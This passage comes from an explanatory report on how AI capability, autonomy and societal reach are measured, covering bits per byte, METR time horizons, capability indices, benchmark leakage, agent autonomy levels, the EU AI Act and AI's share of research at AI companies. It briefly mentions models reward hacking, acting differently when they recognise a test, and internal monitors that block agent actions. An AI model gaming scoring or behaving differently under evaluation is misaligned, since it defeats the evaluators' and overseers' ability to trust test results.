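so both score 0.27 bits per byte. *zip2zip* (2025), a paper on a method for adapting tokenizers, makes the same correction to perplexity itself and calls the per-token version unsuitable for comparing models with different tokenizers.

The problem may even affect comparisons between OpenAI's own models. OpenAI used a tokenizer called cl100k for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, then switched to one called o200k for GPT-4o. Mowshowitz mentions a concern that the published graph may not correct for the change. A tokenizer with a larger vocabulary generally splits text into fewer, longer tokens, which raises the loss per token. If o200k produced 5 per cent fewer tokens on OpenAI's code, GPT-4's loss of 0.91 would become about 0.96. An uncorrected graph would then make the older models look too good and hide some of the progress in pretraining between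 GPT-4 and GPT-5.2.

Bits per byte is an improvement, but it still favors some tokenizers over others. *Tokenizer Myths and Where To Find Them* (Schaeffer and Koyejo, 2026) tested it on untrained models that gave every token in their vocabulary the same probability. These models have learned nothing, so a neutral measure would score them equally, but their scores varied with vocabulary size and were best at around 24,000 tokens for English web text. Two tokenizers with vocabularies of 200,000 differed by 0.88 bits per byte because they split the text into different numbers of tokens. A tokenizer already contains information about which strings of letters are common, which gives some models an advantage before they are trained.

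Training must remove most of that head start, since the leading models in Microsoft's comparison had total scores of only about 0.25 bits per byte on code. But the best and worst of those six models differed by only 0.02 bits per byte, so even a small remaining head start could change their order.

Schaeffer and Koyejo also examined 85 trained models with the same number of layers and the same training documents, but different tokenizers. Bits per byte was only weakly related to the models' scores on four benchmarks. Even on school-level mathematics problems, where the relationship was strongest, it explained less than a tenth of the variation in scores. This is because a model's loss on an answer depends on how well it predicts the answer's form as well as its content. On a multiple-choice question, the loss depends on how much probability the model gives to the offered options in total,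 and how strongly it favours the right one among them. Accuracy depends only on whether the model favours the right option, but changing the tokenizer mostly affected the total probability given to the options.

The result suggests that a small difference in bits per byte between two companies' models is weak evidence that one is more capable. It does not contradict the broad link between loss and ability, because the models tested were small, with 1.0 to 1.6 billion parameters, and similar in quality.

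A better formula cannot solve the problem completely. Schaeffer and Koyejo prove that no measure can have three desirable properties at once: giving the best score only to perfectly accurate predictions, giving equal scores to models that make the same predictions, and giving equal scores to all untrained models. Loss per token lacks the second and third properties, and bits per byte lacks only the third. Bits per byte is therefore the better choice for a shared limit, because under loss per token two companies' models could make identical predictions and get different scores.

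### Microsoft's comparable score

Microsoft avoided these difficulties by using the same tokenizer and text as OpenAI, so the two companies' scores can be compared directly. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, responded to OpenAI's essay by reporting that a model called MAI-2 Base had a log-perplexity of 0.819 on OpenAI's test set, or a perplexity of about 2.3. He placed the model close to the base model of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in the statement, which Mowshowitz reproduces.

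Suleyman called Microsoft's access to that text a special case. The text is OpenAI's internal code, which OpenAI gave permission to use for the test, and most rivals have no such arrangement. Microsoft AI had also adopted OpenAI's tokenizer, o200k, for its earlier base model, partly because it fitted the company's existing tools, although some tokenizers trained in-house had performed better. A company with a different tokenizer could not simply switch for the test, because a model learns to predict the tokens it was trained on. Suleyman therefore expects that companies may have to report bits per byte and will need different test texts.

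An outsider cannot easily test every company's models, because the test requires the probability that a model gave to each token of a chosen text, and most companies' public interfaces do not provide it. Microsoft AI therefore limited its comparison with other companies to models whose weights anyone can download. To get texts it could use for all of these models, it commissioned three of its four tests from outside vendors, so that it could be confident none of the models had trained on them. To score closed models such as Anthropic's or Google's on the same texts, it would need those companies to run the test themselves or let someone else do it.

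## Testing what a model can do

A task test requires only a model's answers, so a tester can run one on a closed model through the interface that customers use, for example by giving it a broken program and checking whether the repair works. Perplexity, which scores a model's predictions, requires access to the model's probabilities. It also largely misses the effects of post-training and long reasoning, which task results reflect.

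Scores from different tests are hard to compare. A score of 70 per cent on an easy test may show less ability than 20 per cent on a difficult one, and a test stops being informative once models answer nearly everything correctly. Evaluators have tried to address these problems by converting results into hours of human work, points on a combined index, or levels defined by comparison with people.

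### Hours of human work

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, rates a task by how long a skilled person needs to finish it. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) proposed the 50 per cent time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes in half of its attempts. The two hours in a two-hour horizon are the person's working time, not the model's. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, AI agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

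METR hires specialists in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, and asks them to finish each task as fast as they can. The specialists generally get the same instructions and tools as the model. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times taken in successful attempts, so if one person takes two hours and another takes eight, the task counts as four hours long.

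METR's staff then use a small set of practice tasks to choose a scaffold, the software that gives a model its tools and feeds the results back to it, and to fix any failures unrelated to the model's ability. They run the model six times on each task in a separate, larger set. Reviewers check suspicious runs for reward hacking, in which a model satisfies the scoring program without doing the work. The process takes at least one to two weeks.

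The last step is to fit a curve that predicts success from task length. In its simplest form, the curve is

chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + t ÷ h)

where t is the human time for the task and h is the 50 per cent horizon. Take a model with a horizon of 12 hours. On a 12-hour task its chance is 1 ÷ 2, or 50 per cent, and on a 24-hour task it is 1 ÷ 3, or 33 per cent. To find the length at which it succeeds 80 per cent of the time, set 1 + t ÷ 12 equal to 1 ÷ 0.8, which is 1.25. That gives t = 3 hours.

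Real curves also vary in steepness. METR first estimated a 50 per cent horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, and *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*, published by The Decoder, reports that its 80 per cent horizon was only 27 minutes, compared with the 72 minutes the simple curve would have given. Opus 4.5 was much better than its predecessors at long tasks but only about as dependable as older models on short ones, so under a limit based on the 80 per cent horizon it might have counted as no more capable than they were.

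A model with a 50 per cent success rate on tasks of a given length may still succeed or fail consistently on many of them. OpenAI's GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of between 90 minutes and three hours, METR found that it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

### Running out of hard tasks

The horizons grew quickly, from 4 minutes for GPT-4 in March 2023 to 40 minutes for o1 in December 2024, 3 hours for GPT-5 in August 2025 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026 (Lee, 2026, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*). The uncertainty range for Opus 4.6 was 5 to 66 hours because, as Lee explains, METR needs some tasks that a model can do and some that it can't, and Opus 4.6 had solved some of the hardest in the set.

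METR tested an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in March 2026 and found a time horizon of "at least 16 hours", with an interval of 8.5 to 55 hours, according to The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos*. METR estimates that only five of its 228 tasks would take a person 16 hours or longer. With so few long tasks, one badly written task could shift the result a good deal. METR now labels all its measurements above 16 hours unreliable.

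Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of the AI industry, thinks people made too much of this. In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, he points out that the tasks were too short to measure Mythos's horizon at a 50 per cent success rate but long enough at 80 or 95 per cent. He is right about 80 per cent, where the horizon was about 4 hours, though horizons at much higher rates are hard to measure. METR says that measuring a 99 per cent horizon would take many more tasks, all very short, and that a few broken ones could distort the result.

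METR also has few human completion times for long tasks. When it enlarged its suite from 170 to 228 tasks, the number lasting eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31, but METR had timed people on only five of those 31 and relied on estimates for the others. The new mix of tasks changed the scores of the same models. GPT-5's horizon rose from 138 to 214 minutes, while the horizon of one GPT-4 version fell from 8.5 minutes to 3.6. The estimated doubling time since 2023 shortened from 165 days to 131.

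*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data to allow for errors in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every version, but individual horizons were much less stable. If METR's testers were consistently faster or slower than typical specialists, by as much as specialists usually differ from one another, every horizon would shift by a factor of 2.3. Counting the people who tried a task and failed would raise horizons by 28 to 47 per cent. The measure is therefore better evidence of how fast models are improving than of how capable any one model is, and a legal limit of, say, 16 hours would depend on the weaker evidence about a single model.

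Equal proportional increases in human time may not add equal difficulty for a model, either. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, recomputed the time horizons of 26 AIs without assuming that difficulty for a model rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Difficulty hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes, so going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier for a model than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

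METR published a newer version on 20 November 2026 in Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, whose full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises MIT Technology Review's coverage, the new suite includes far longer and more open-ended tasks. Some abilities were still improving exponentially, but models did worse on work that called for judgement. When asked to design new tests for AI, they produced none that METR's staff considered useful, and they graded philosophical arguments worse than people did.

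METR is also trying a measure in dollars, the "expenditure horizon", which is the budget at which an AI and a human expert would achieve the same improvement. On a smaller budget the AI would achieve more, and on a larger one the human would. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes a trial on a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. People needed about 16 hours for each one per cent gain in speed, or roughly $2,500 at $150 an hour. Six AI models, each allowed to spend up to $10,000 a run, had expenditure horizons between $0 and $3,300. The measure gives credit for partial progress and includes the cost of experiments, but so far it covers only one contest, and METR considers the human cost very uncertain.

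### Tidy tasks and real work

METR's tasks are self-contained and a program can mark them, which is true of few real jobs. Nathan Witkin argues in *Against the METR graph* that the benchmark shows almost nothing about whether AI could replace human workers. His first reason is that the tasks involve no cooperation, little need to economise on resources and hardly any penalty for mistakes. His second is that METR drew its human testers from a small and biased sample. METR concedes much of the first point and itself lists ways its tasks differ from real work. It adds that its testers lack the background knowledge of someone who does the job every day, so a two-hour task is one that a new hire could finish in two hours.

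OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) uses the company's own records to estimate how often agents succeeded at research work there. In October they completed 46 per cent of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 per cent in March. They also completed 35 per cent of tasks that would take four to eight hours. Success rates ranged from 79 per cent for monitoring training runs to 25 per cent for writing the code that serves models to users.

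A METR-style curve drawn through the two October figures, with 3 and 6 hours as the midpoints, gives a 50 per cent horizon of a little over two hours and an 80 per cent horizon of about 17 minutes. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam adjusts OpenAI's data for ambiguous requests and faulty tools and finds an 80 per cent horizon of 16 minutes. He finds about nine minutes in similar data from Google. He calculates that the usual extrapolations from benchmarks overstate these real horizons by factors of 33 and 41.

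Part of that gap arises because task length is measured by how long a person takes, which depends on the person's experience. An OpenAI researcher who knows the codebase may finish in ten minutes what would take a newcomer an hour, and Naam mentions estimates that this effect could be as large as tenfold. That would not explain the whole gap, which is a factor of 33. Both sets of data still show rapid improvement. In OpenAI's data, the success rate on the longer tasks nearly tripled in seven months, from 13 to 35 per cent.

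### Combining many benchmarks

According to Epoch AI's *Interpreting ECI*, benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years, meaning that the best models get so close to full marks that the scores no longer separate them. A benchmark from 2023 therefore can't rank the models of 2026, and the models of 2023 have no scores on new benchmarks. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines scores from 41 benchmarks to put old and new models on one scale. It estimates each benchmark's difficulty from the results of models that have taken several of them.

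The method is item response theory, which examiners developed to compare people who sat different papers. Each benchmark has a difficulty, D, and a slope, s, and each model has a capability, C. *A benchmark is a sensor* sets out the formula, which in its usual form is

expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−s × (C − D)))

A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50 per cent. The slope determines how quickly the score rises as capability increases above that level.

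On an invented benchmark with a difficulty of 150 and a slope of 0.1, a model with a capability of 140 should score 1 ÷ (1 + e¹), or 27 per cent, and one at 160 should score 73 per cent. The formula also works backwards, so a new model that scores 82 per cent must have a capability of about 165. If the same model scores 30 per cent on a harder benchmark with a difficulty of 170 and the same slope, that result implies a capability of about 162. The index uses the value that best fits both results, here around 163.

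An easy benchmark adds almost no information to that estimate. If its difficulty is 120, a score of 98 per cent implies a capability of 159 and a score of 99 per cent implies 166. One percentage point, which could come from a few mislabelled answers, moves the estimate by seven points. Near 50 per cent, the same change would move the estimate by less than half a point.

The ECI scale is arbitrary. *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index*, a post on the forum LessWrong, notes that Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5, at its medium effort setting, at 150. Small gaps can matter a lot. GPT-5 nano, at 138.8, scored 8 per cent on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, while GPT-5 mini, at 142.0, scored 19 per cent. According to Naam, about five points have corresponded to a doubling of METR's 80 per cent horizon. By that rule, the 20 points between Claude 3.5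 Sonnet and GPT-5 would mean four doublings, or a sixteenfold increase.

The benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis publishes a similar index with its own tests and scale. In late November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 led it at maximum effort, as Mowshowitz reports in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. At a lower effort setting, the leading models all tied at 62. A regulator using an index would have to specify which setting counts, since the same weights can get different scores depending on how much computation the customer pays for.

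Rating models with a single number also means assuming that each is uniformly strong or weak across tasks. Some benchmarks are trivial for people and hard for AI, which no single scale of difficulty can represent. Epoch AI has itself found that benchmark scores contain a second pattern, separate from general capability, which it calls "Claudiness". The LessWrong post uses four axes instead of one, which describes the models better but doesn't give lawmakers a single threshold to set.

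Gregory Lewis makes a more basic objection in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*. He compares the index to IQ, where nobody supposes that the step from 85 to 100 is the same amount of intelligence as the step from 115 to 130. The statistical model behind the scale determines the size of the steps. This matters little when ranking two AI models but a lot when measuring how fast they improve. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports METR's finding that scores on Anthropic's in-house version of the index have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with an interval of 1.5 to 2.8. If points are easier to gain at the top of the scale than lower down, some of that acceleration is an artifact of the scale.

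Anthropic's index is also hard to check against Epoch AI's public one. It draws on hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal, and the two indexes share too few tests for their scores to be comparable.

### Levels set against human ability

Some scales describe broad stages of ability rather than measuring it finely. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries that advises governments on policy, published its AI Capability Indicators in 2025. The indicators are nine scales covering abilities such as language, problem solving, social interaction, vision and handling objects. Each scale has five levels, and the fifth describes performance equivalent to a human's. Experts in AI and psychology wrote the level descriptions, reviewed the published evidence and judged which level the best systems had reached. They rated the language models of late 2024 at level 3 for language and robots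 at level 2 for handling objects.

A minister can understand that result without mathematical training, and nine separate scales show that AI's abilities are uneven, which a single index would not. But the placements depend on a panel's judgement, and panels work slowly. The OECD's first ratings describe systems from before most of the growth in AI's ability to do long tasks autonomously, and a panel would need to repeat the ratings every few months to keep up.

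Google DeepMind researchers proposed a scale for artificial general intelligence (AGI) in 2023. A "competent" system performs at least as well as the median skilled adult, an "expert" system reaches the 90th percentile, a "virtuoso" system reaches the 99th, and a "superhuman" system outperforms everyone. Below these is "emerging", for systems equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person. A separate rating records whether the system reaches its level on one narrow task or on most cognitive tasks. The researchers classed AlphaGo as a narrow virtuoso and ChatGPT as an emerging AGI. They did not supply tests for deciding which level a general system had reached, so two companies could rate the same model differently.

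In 2026, the company published work intended to fill that gap. It divides cognition into ten faculties, including memory, attention, reasoning and social cognition. Evaluators would give held-out tests of each faculty to an AI and to a representative sample of adults, then report where the AI falls in the human range. This makes the rating reproducible, but it still depends on which people are sampled. For example, a translation system that beats nine in ten adults may beat few professional translators.

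### Leaked questions and weak set-ups

All of these scales depend on the underlying tests. Models learn from text gathered across the internet, so if a test's questions and answers are online, a model may have memorised some of them. Suppose a model can solve 60 per cent of a test without memorisation, and has memorised the answers to a tenth of the questions. It will score 10 + 0.6 × 90, or 64 per cent, and nobody can tell from the score alone that memorisation raised it.

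Test makers usually keep some questions secret in case models have been trained on the public ones. *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026) explains that the Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI built Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, because models had passed 90 per cent on older tests. The organisers published the main set but held back a private one, which they use to check whether models have been fitted to the public questions, as Scale AI's *Humanity's Last Exam (Preview)* (2025) says. A model that does much better on the public set than on the private one has probably seen the public questions. METR protects its private tasks by testing open models only through providers that keep no record of the data they handle.

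The exam also shows how the choice of questions affects a score. Its organisers removed every question that the models of the day could answer, so early scores were bound to be low. When the exam launched in January 2025, OpenAI's o1 had the top score, 8.3 per cent. By February 2026 Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think had reached 48.4 per cent, according to Live Science's *Acing this new AI exam* (2026), which puts human experts at around 90 per cent in their own fields. Some of that rise is real progress, but some may have come from choosing questions that kept the first scores near zero.

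Weak elicitation biases results in the other direction, because the test fails to bring out the model's full ability. METR saw this when it moved its tests to new software and ran the same tasks on the old and new versions. OpenAI's o3 had a horizon of 94 minutes with the old software and 78 with the new, and GPT-4o's fell from 9.2 minutes to 6. Both models did significantly better with the old software, apparently because its scaffold suited them. Differences of this size would matter for a model just below a limit, and a developer hoping to stay below one would have no reason to look for a better scaffold. A model may also behave differently if it recognises that it is being tested, which no scaffold can fix.

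### The ceiling and the floor

A capability test is meant to find a model's ceiling, the best it can do. A model's floor is what it does every time. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues at Google (2026) measured both in *Humanity's First Exam* by giving 18 models 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in families of four close variants.

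The five best models answered 96 to 98 per cent correctly on a single try. When the team allowed several attempts and counted a family as passed if the model succeeded at least once, all five scored 100 per cent. When it required consistent success across repeated tries and variants, they averaged 86 per cent. The weakest of the 18 models scored 80 percentage points lower when it had to succeed consistently than when one success was enough.

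Small error rates compound over long tasks. A model that is right 97 per cent of the time, with independent errors, gets four answers in a row right 89 per cent of the time, and 100 in a row only about 5 per cent of the time. An agent that pays invoices or edits a company's records also works through many steps in sequence, although it can catch and correct some of its own errors.

The test overstates how often models fail at everyday questions, because it includes only questions that at least one of five models had already got wrong. Images accounted for 73 per cent of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning time helped far less with images than with text. The minimum performance of an agent that works only with text is probably higher than these averages suggest.

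Which measure of a model's ability matters depends on the danger. Someone using a model to break into a bank's network can run it a hundred times and needs only one success, so the ceiling is the right measure for deciding who should have access to the model. A bank that lets the same model approve payments needs it to be right every time, so a high ceiling gives the bank little reassurance.

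## Measuring autonomy, reach and influence

Testers can measure how often a model makes mistakes, but their tests cannot show whether a bank lets it approve payments without a clerk, how many other banks do the same, or whether anyone at these banks could still do the job by hand. Learning how people use the model takes other evidence, such as an agent's settings, a company's customer records and the work logs of its research staff. This evidence is fairly good for a single agent and much thinner for a whole society.

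### How much an agent does alone

*Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) describes an agent by a profile of four ratings. Autonomy is how far the agent can act without outside direction. Efficacy is how much it can change its surroundings, which depends on the strength of its effects and on whether they occur in a simulation, through a computer network or in the physical world. Goal complexity is how complicated a goal it can pursue, including whether it can break the goal into smaller steps. Generality is the range of tasks and settings it can handle.

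Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, rate only autonomy, and define each level by the user's role:

1. An operator makes the decisions, and the agent helps on request.
2. A collaborator plans and works alongside the agent.
3. A consultant gives advice and preferences when asked, while the agent takes the lead.
4. An approver gives permission for risky actions, or for others specified in advance.
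5. An observer watches and can stop the agent.

They treat the level as the designer's choice, separate from the model's capability, so a developer could build a level 1 product on a very strong model.

Suppose a software company gives the same coding agent two different set-ups. The ratings below are one reasonable reading of the two schemes.

| | Works on a copy of the code and asks before publishing a change | Works overnight and publishes changes to customers itself |
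|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | Intermediate | High |
| Efficacy | Low, because nothing outside the copy changes without a person's consent | High, because a bad change reaches every customer |
| Goal complexity | Fairly high, because it can turn "fix the checkout page" into dozens of steps | The same |
| Generality | Moderate, because it can do most programming work but little else | The same |
| User's role | Approver (level 4) | Observer (level 5) |

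The rows that differ depend on permissions, which an auditor can check by looking at whether the agent holds a password for the live system. The rows that stay the same depend on the model, and rating them requires the kind of testing that produces time horizons. The ratings are ordered categories, so the step from "intermediate" to "high" has no defined size, and two assessors could disagree about where it falls.

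An autonomy level also describes how a system is set up, which may not match how people use it. An approver who clicks "yes" every time without reading is an observer in practice. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) provides some evidence of actual use, from about 400,000 sessions with Claude Code, the company's coding agent, between October 2025 and April 2026. In a typical session, people made most of the decisions about what to do, and Claude made most of the decisions about how to do it. That puts the typical user somewhere between collaborator and consultant. Claude also did more work per instruction for people who knew more about the subject, so the same agent with the same settings acts more independently for an expert than for a beginner.

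Benzinga's *Anthropic's Claude Study Reveals Surprising Shift in How Humans Work With AI* (2026) describes research on roughly 250,000 conversations with Claude. In more than half of them, people delegated consequential tasks. Both studies cover only one company's products, and their results depend on what the researchers counted as a planning decision or a consequential task.

Supervision is spread thinner inside the AI companies. At OpenAI, two-thirds of researchers ran four or more agents at once at their busiest times, too many to watch closely, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026). Still, OpenAI found that people had stepped in at least once in over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours.

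Anthropic had about 30,000 agents running at once on its main internal platform in August 2026. A program checked every action before the agent carried it out and blocked about one in 47,000, or roughly 21,000 that month. A second program flagged about 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and about 50 of those reached a person, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* Feng and colleagues' autonomy levels do not fit this arrangement well, because the approver is usually another program.

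### Counting users under the EU AI Act

Annex XIII of the EU AI Act loosely defines reach. It lists what the European Commission must consider when deciding whether a general-purpose model trained with less than 10²⁵ FLOP poses systemic risk.

| Criterion | What officials can count | What they must judge |
|---|---|---|
| Number of parameters | The number itself, if the developer discloses it | Nothing |
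| Quality or size of the training data | Size, in tokens | Quality |
| Training compute, or its cost, time or energy use | An estimate | Which method to trust |
| Kinds of input and output, such as text, images or biological sequences | The kinds | What counts as state of the art for each |
| Benchmarks and evaluations, including adaptability, autonomy, scalability and access to tools | Test scores and a list of tools | Whether the scores and tools amount to a dangerous capability |
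| Reach in the EU market | Registered business users in the EU, with a presumption of high impact from 10,000 | Impact, if the number is lower |
| Registered end users | The number | How many is a lot, since the annex sets no figure |

Ten thousand business users is a low bar for the largest developers. The Tribune's *OpenAI's research organization runs 3.1 agent-workdays of effort for every one workday* reports that OpenAI has more than one billion weekly users and 2.5 million corporate customers worldwide. If 0.4 per cent of those customers were in the EU and used the same model, that model would qualify. The criterion is more useful for finding models that a compute threshold would miss, such as a cheap, modest one that 30,000 firms have built into their products.

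The number of registered businesses using a model is a poor measure of its influence, however. Ten thousand florists count the same as ten thousand hospitals. An airline that puts a model into its booking system counts as one business user, although millions of passengers may use the model. If a developer lets anyone download a model's weights, people can run it without registering, so the most widely copied models may have the least reliable counts.

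The number of users doesn't show how much each of them relies on the system. OpenAI found that its users' daily interactions rose by about half in the six months after an account's first month, and that the number of different tasks they attempted doubled. The share of a user's working day spent using the system would be a better measure of dependence, but the developer sees only the hours spent in its own product.

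Access to tools is hard to count because the annex covers the model, while tools mostly belong to a deployment. In the example of the furniture importer, the importer connected the model to its own bank account, and the developer may never have known. A developer's list of supported tools therefore gives officials only a minimum. To learn which tools customers have connected, officials would need records from the customers.

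### AI's share of AI research

AI companies' internal use of AI involves few people compared with a billion weekly users, but it could have more effect on how powerful later systems become. Proposals to delay the use of new models in research would restrict this internal use, so regulators would need a way to measure it. Developers have begun to publish their own figures on it.

OpenAI's best-known figure is 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labour in its research organisation, as of mid-August 2026. The company added up the hours that coding agents spent running, converted them into eight-hour days and divided by the days its people worked. Before June, the agents' total had been lower than the humans'. In hours, the August ratio is

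3.1 × 8 = 24.8 hours of agent time per human workday,

which is a little more than one agent running around the clock for each person.

Running time is a poor measure of results. An agent stuck on a missing file for eight hours overnight adds a full workday to the total. A model that does a day's work in an hour adds only an eighth of a workday, so a faster model could lower the ratio. OpenAI's count of "researchers" also includes managers and people who build infrastructure, and its records cover most but not all of the agents' activity.

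Infobae reports a later figure of 5.7 agent-workdays per researcher per calendar day, 11 times the level in May. The August figure of 3.1 is per human workday, so comparing the two directly would understate the growth. If researchers work five days in seven, 5.7 per calendar day is 5.7 × 7 ÷ 5, or about 8 per human workday. That would be about two and a half times the August figure, assuming both figures cover the same people.

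The agents contributed much less to deciding what to try. In OpenAI's data, high-level planning made up a minimal share of their output. Infobae reports that researchers credited people with every central idea in the pretraining of GPT-6 Astra, released in September. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, some pretraining researchers had developed ideas in conversations with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and one credited it with key insights. These accounts are recollections and may overstate the role of either the researchers or Codex, but they describe a change that a count of hours would have missed.

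Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* tries to measure the share of research work that AI does. Its index uses a scale from Epoch AI that runs from AL0, where AI has no part in a task, to AL5, where it works with no human involved. At AL3 the AI "collaborates", doing large parts of a task under close direction. At AL4 it "leads", completing most of a task from a high-level instruction while a person supervises. According to Mint, Anthropic rated its work from internal records, including Slack messages. By August 2026, Claude led 26 per cent of the work, led or collaborated on more than 90 per cent, and did none of it at AL5.

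The headline figure therefore depends heavily on where the raters draw the line between collaborating and leading. About 64 per cent of the work was at AL3. If a slightly more generous rater had moved a quarter of that up a level, the figure would have been 42 per cent instead of 26. Anthropic acknowledges that the industry has no standard method and that using AI to evaluate AI-generated work carries risks, according to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*.

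Accounts also differ on the starting share, though the rise is large in either case. The Business Times' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*, which carries a Reuters report, puts it at 1 per cent in March. Rediff's *Why Anthropic Wants A 'Speed Limit' On AI's Self-Improvement* (2026) quotes Michael Sellitto, an Anthropic policy executive, who put it at 3 per cent that month. Sellitto also described the 26 per cent as a share of the process of building a new model, whereas the company more precisely calls it a share of its measured AI research and development work.

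Another weakness of measuring AI's share of work is that having AI changes which work a company does, as a commenter on the blog of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, pointed out. If researchers use agents to run hundreds of small experiments they would not otherwise have bothered with, AI's share rises even though the people do just as much as before.

Code output has the same problem. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* used the amount of code shipped per engineer as evidence of acceleration. That figure had risen eightfold, which the company conceded overstates the gain in productivity, and its staff's median estimate of their own gain was fourfold, as The Decoder reported. Thomas Kwa, a METR researcher, has tried to estimate research speed from code output. If engineers once spent half their time on coding and half on everything else, and every project needs both in fixed proportions,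 then even if coding took no time at all, they could finish only twice as many projects and ship only twice as much code. An eightfold rise therefore means that the proportions changed, probably because engineers now write code that was not worth the effort before. How much that extra code adds to research is disputed, and Kwa notes that others at METR disagree with his conclusions.

The fourfold estimate is weak evidence too. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report and gave little weight to a staff survey on model use, because the sample was small and the questions were coarse and badly framed. METR's earlier research had also found that people answer questions like these poorly.

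None of these figures measures the speed of research. If AI did its 26 per cent of the work instantly and gave no help with the rest, research would take 74 per cent of the original time, making it about 1.35 times as fast. If AI also halved the time needed for the 64 per cent on which it collaborates, research would take 42 per cent of the original time (10 + 32), making it about 2.4 times as fast. The speed-up depends mostly on how much AI helps with the shared work, which the index does not record.

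Anthropic's own estimate falls inside that range. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) reports that in August the company considered its research significantly faster because of AI, but not yet twice as fast. METR then examined the question using Anthropic's internal data, scores for unreleased models and staff interviews. According to Globaia's summary, METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised by a figure of 1.3 or 3 times. It attributed about 80 per cent of the speed-up to AI, which contributed mostly by helping researchers rather than by working alone.

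If the pace doubled and AI supplied four-fifths of the increase, AI raised the pace by a factor of about 1.8, close to what Anthropic had said. The two figures agree less closely than they seem to, because METR compared Anthropic with its own past, when researchers already had some help from AI, while Anthropic compared its research with how it would have gone without AI. Outsiders also cannot retrace METR's reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help competitors, though METR could publish its main conclusions freely. METR's assessment is still better evidence than a company's own index, because METR chose what to look at and had no product to sell.

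### Influence on society

Unlike a laboratory, society as a whole keeps no records of who did what. The two best-developed schemes for describing AI's influence on society provide frameworks but no measurements.

The AI Power Disparity Index would track how AI shifts power among groups such as technology companies, governments, academics and the public. It concerns what Lazar calls "power over" others, an idea that the political scientist Robert Dahl defined in 1957. For example, an AI company's chatbot might summarise a small newspaper's articles. The company's bases of power are its resources, such as its model, money and millions of users. Its means are the ways it uses those resources, such as offering to pay for articles or threatening to leave the newspaper out of the chatbot's answers. The scope of its power is the set of decisions it can affect, such as whether the newspaper blocks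 the chatbot from its site. The degree is how likely the newspaper becomes to decide as the company wants. The index would also include what the company would give up to apply pressure, what the newspaper would lose by refusing, and how many newspapers are in the same position.

Dahl expressed power as the difference between two probabilities. If the newspaper would let the chatbot in with a probability of 0.3 without the company's pressure and 0.8 under it, the company's power over that decision is 0.5. The 0.3 is hard to measure because nobody can observe what the newspaper would have done without the pressure. Researchers could estimate it if the company made its offer to some newspapers and not to others, but they would have to repeat the experiment for every kind of decision.

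The index has no data yet. A standard handbook for building such indices sets out ten steps, and the index's designers have taken the first, developing a theory. For the rest, they recommend the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see a summary of the group's answers and revise their own over several rounds. This would settle which indicators to use and how to weight them, but someone would still have to collect the numbers. Some already exist in scattered form. OpenAI asked its researchers what they would give up to keep their coding agents for three months, and the median answers to two separate questions were 30 per cent of their team's compute and 40 per cent of its staff. These answers give an estimate of how much the researchers would lose by giving up the agents, although the questions were hypothetical and exaggerating had no consequences for the respondents.

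The Power Disparity Index attributes power to people and organisations and treats AI as one of their resources. By contrast, *The Digital Gorilla* (Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet, 2026) argues that some AI systems have become centres of power themselves, because they screen job applicants, decide on loans, select what people read and execute trades with little human involvement. It therefore counts these systems among its "Four Societal Actors", alongside people, the state and enterprises. The argument does not depend on whether the systems are conscious or deserve rights.

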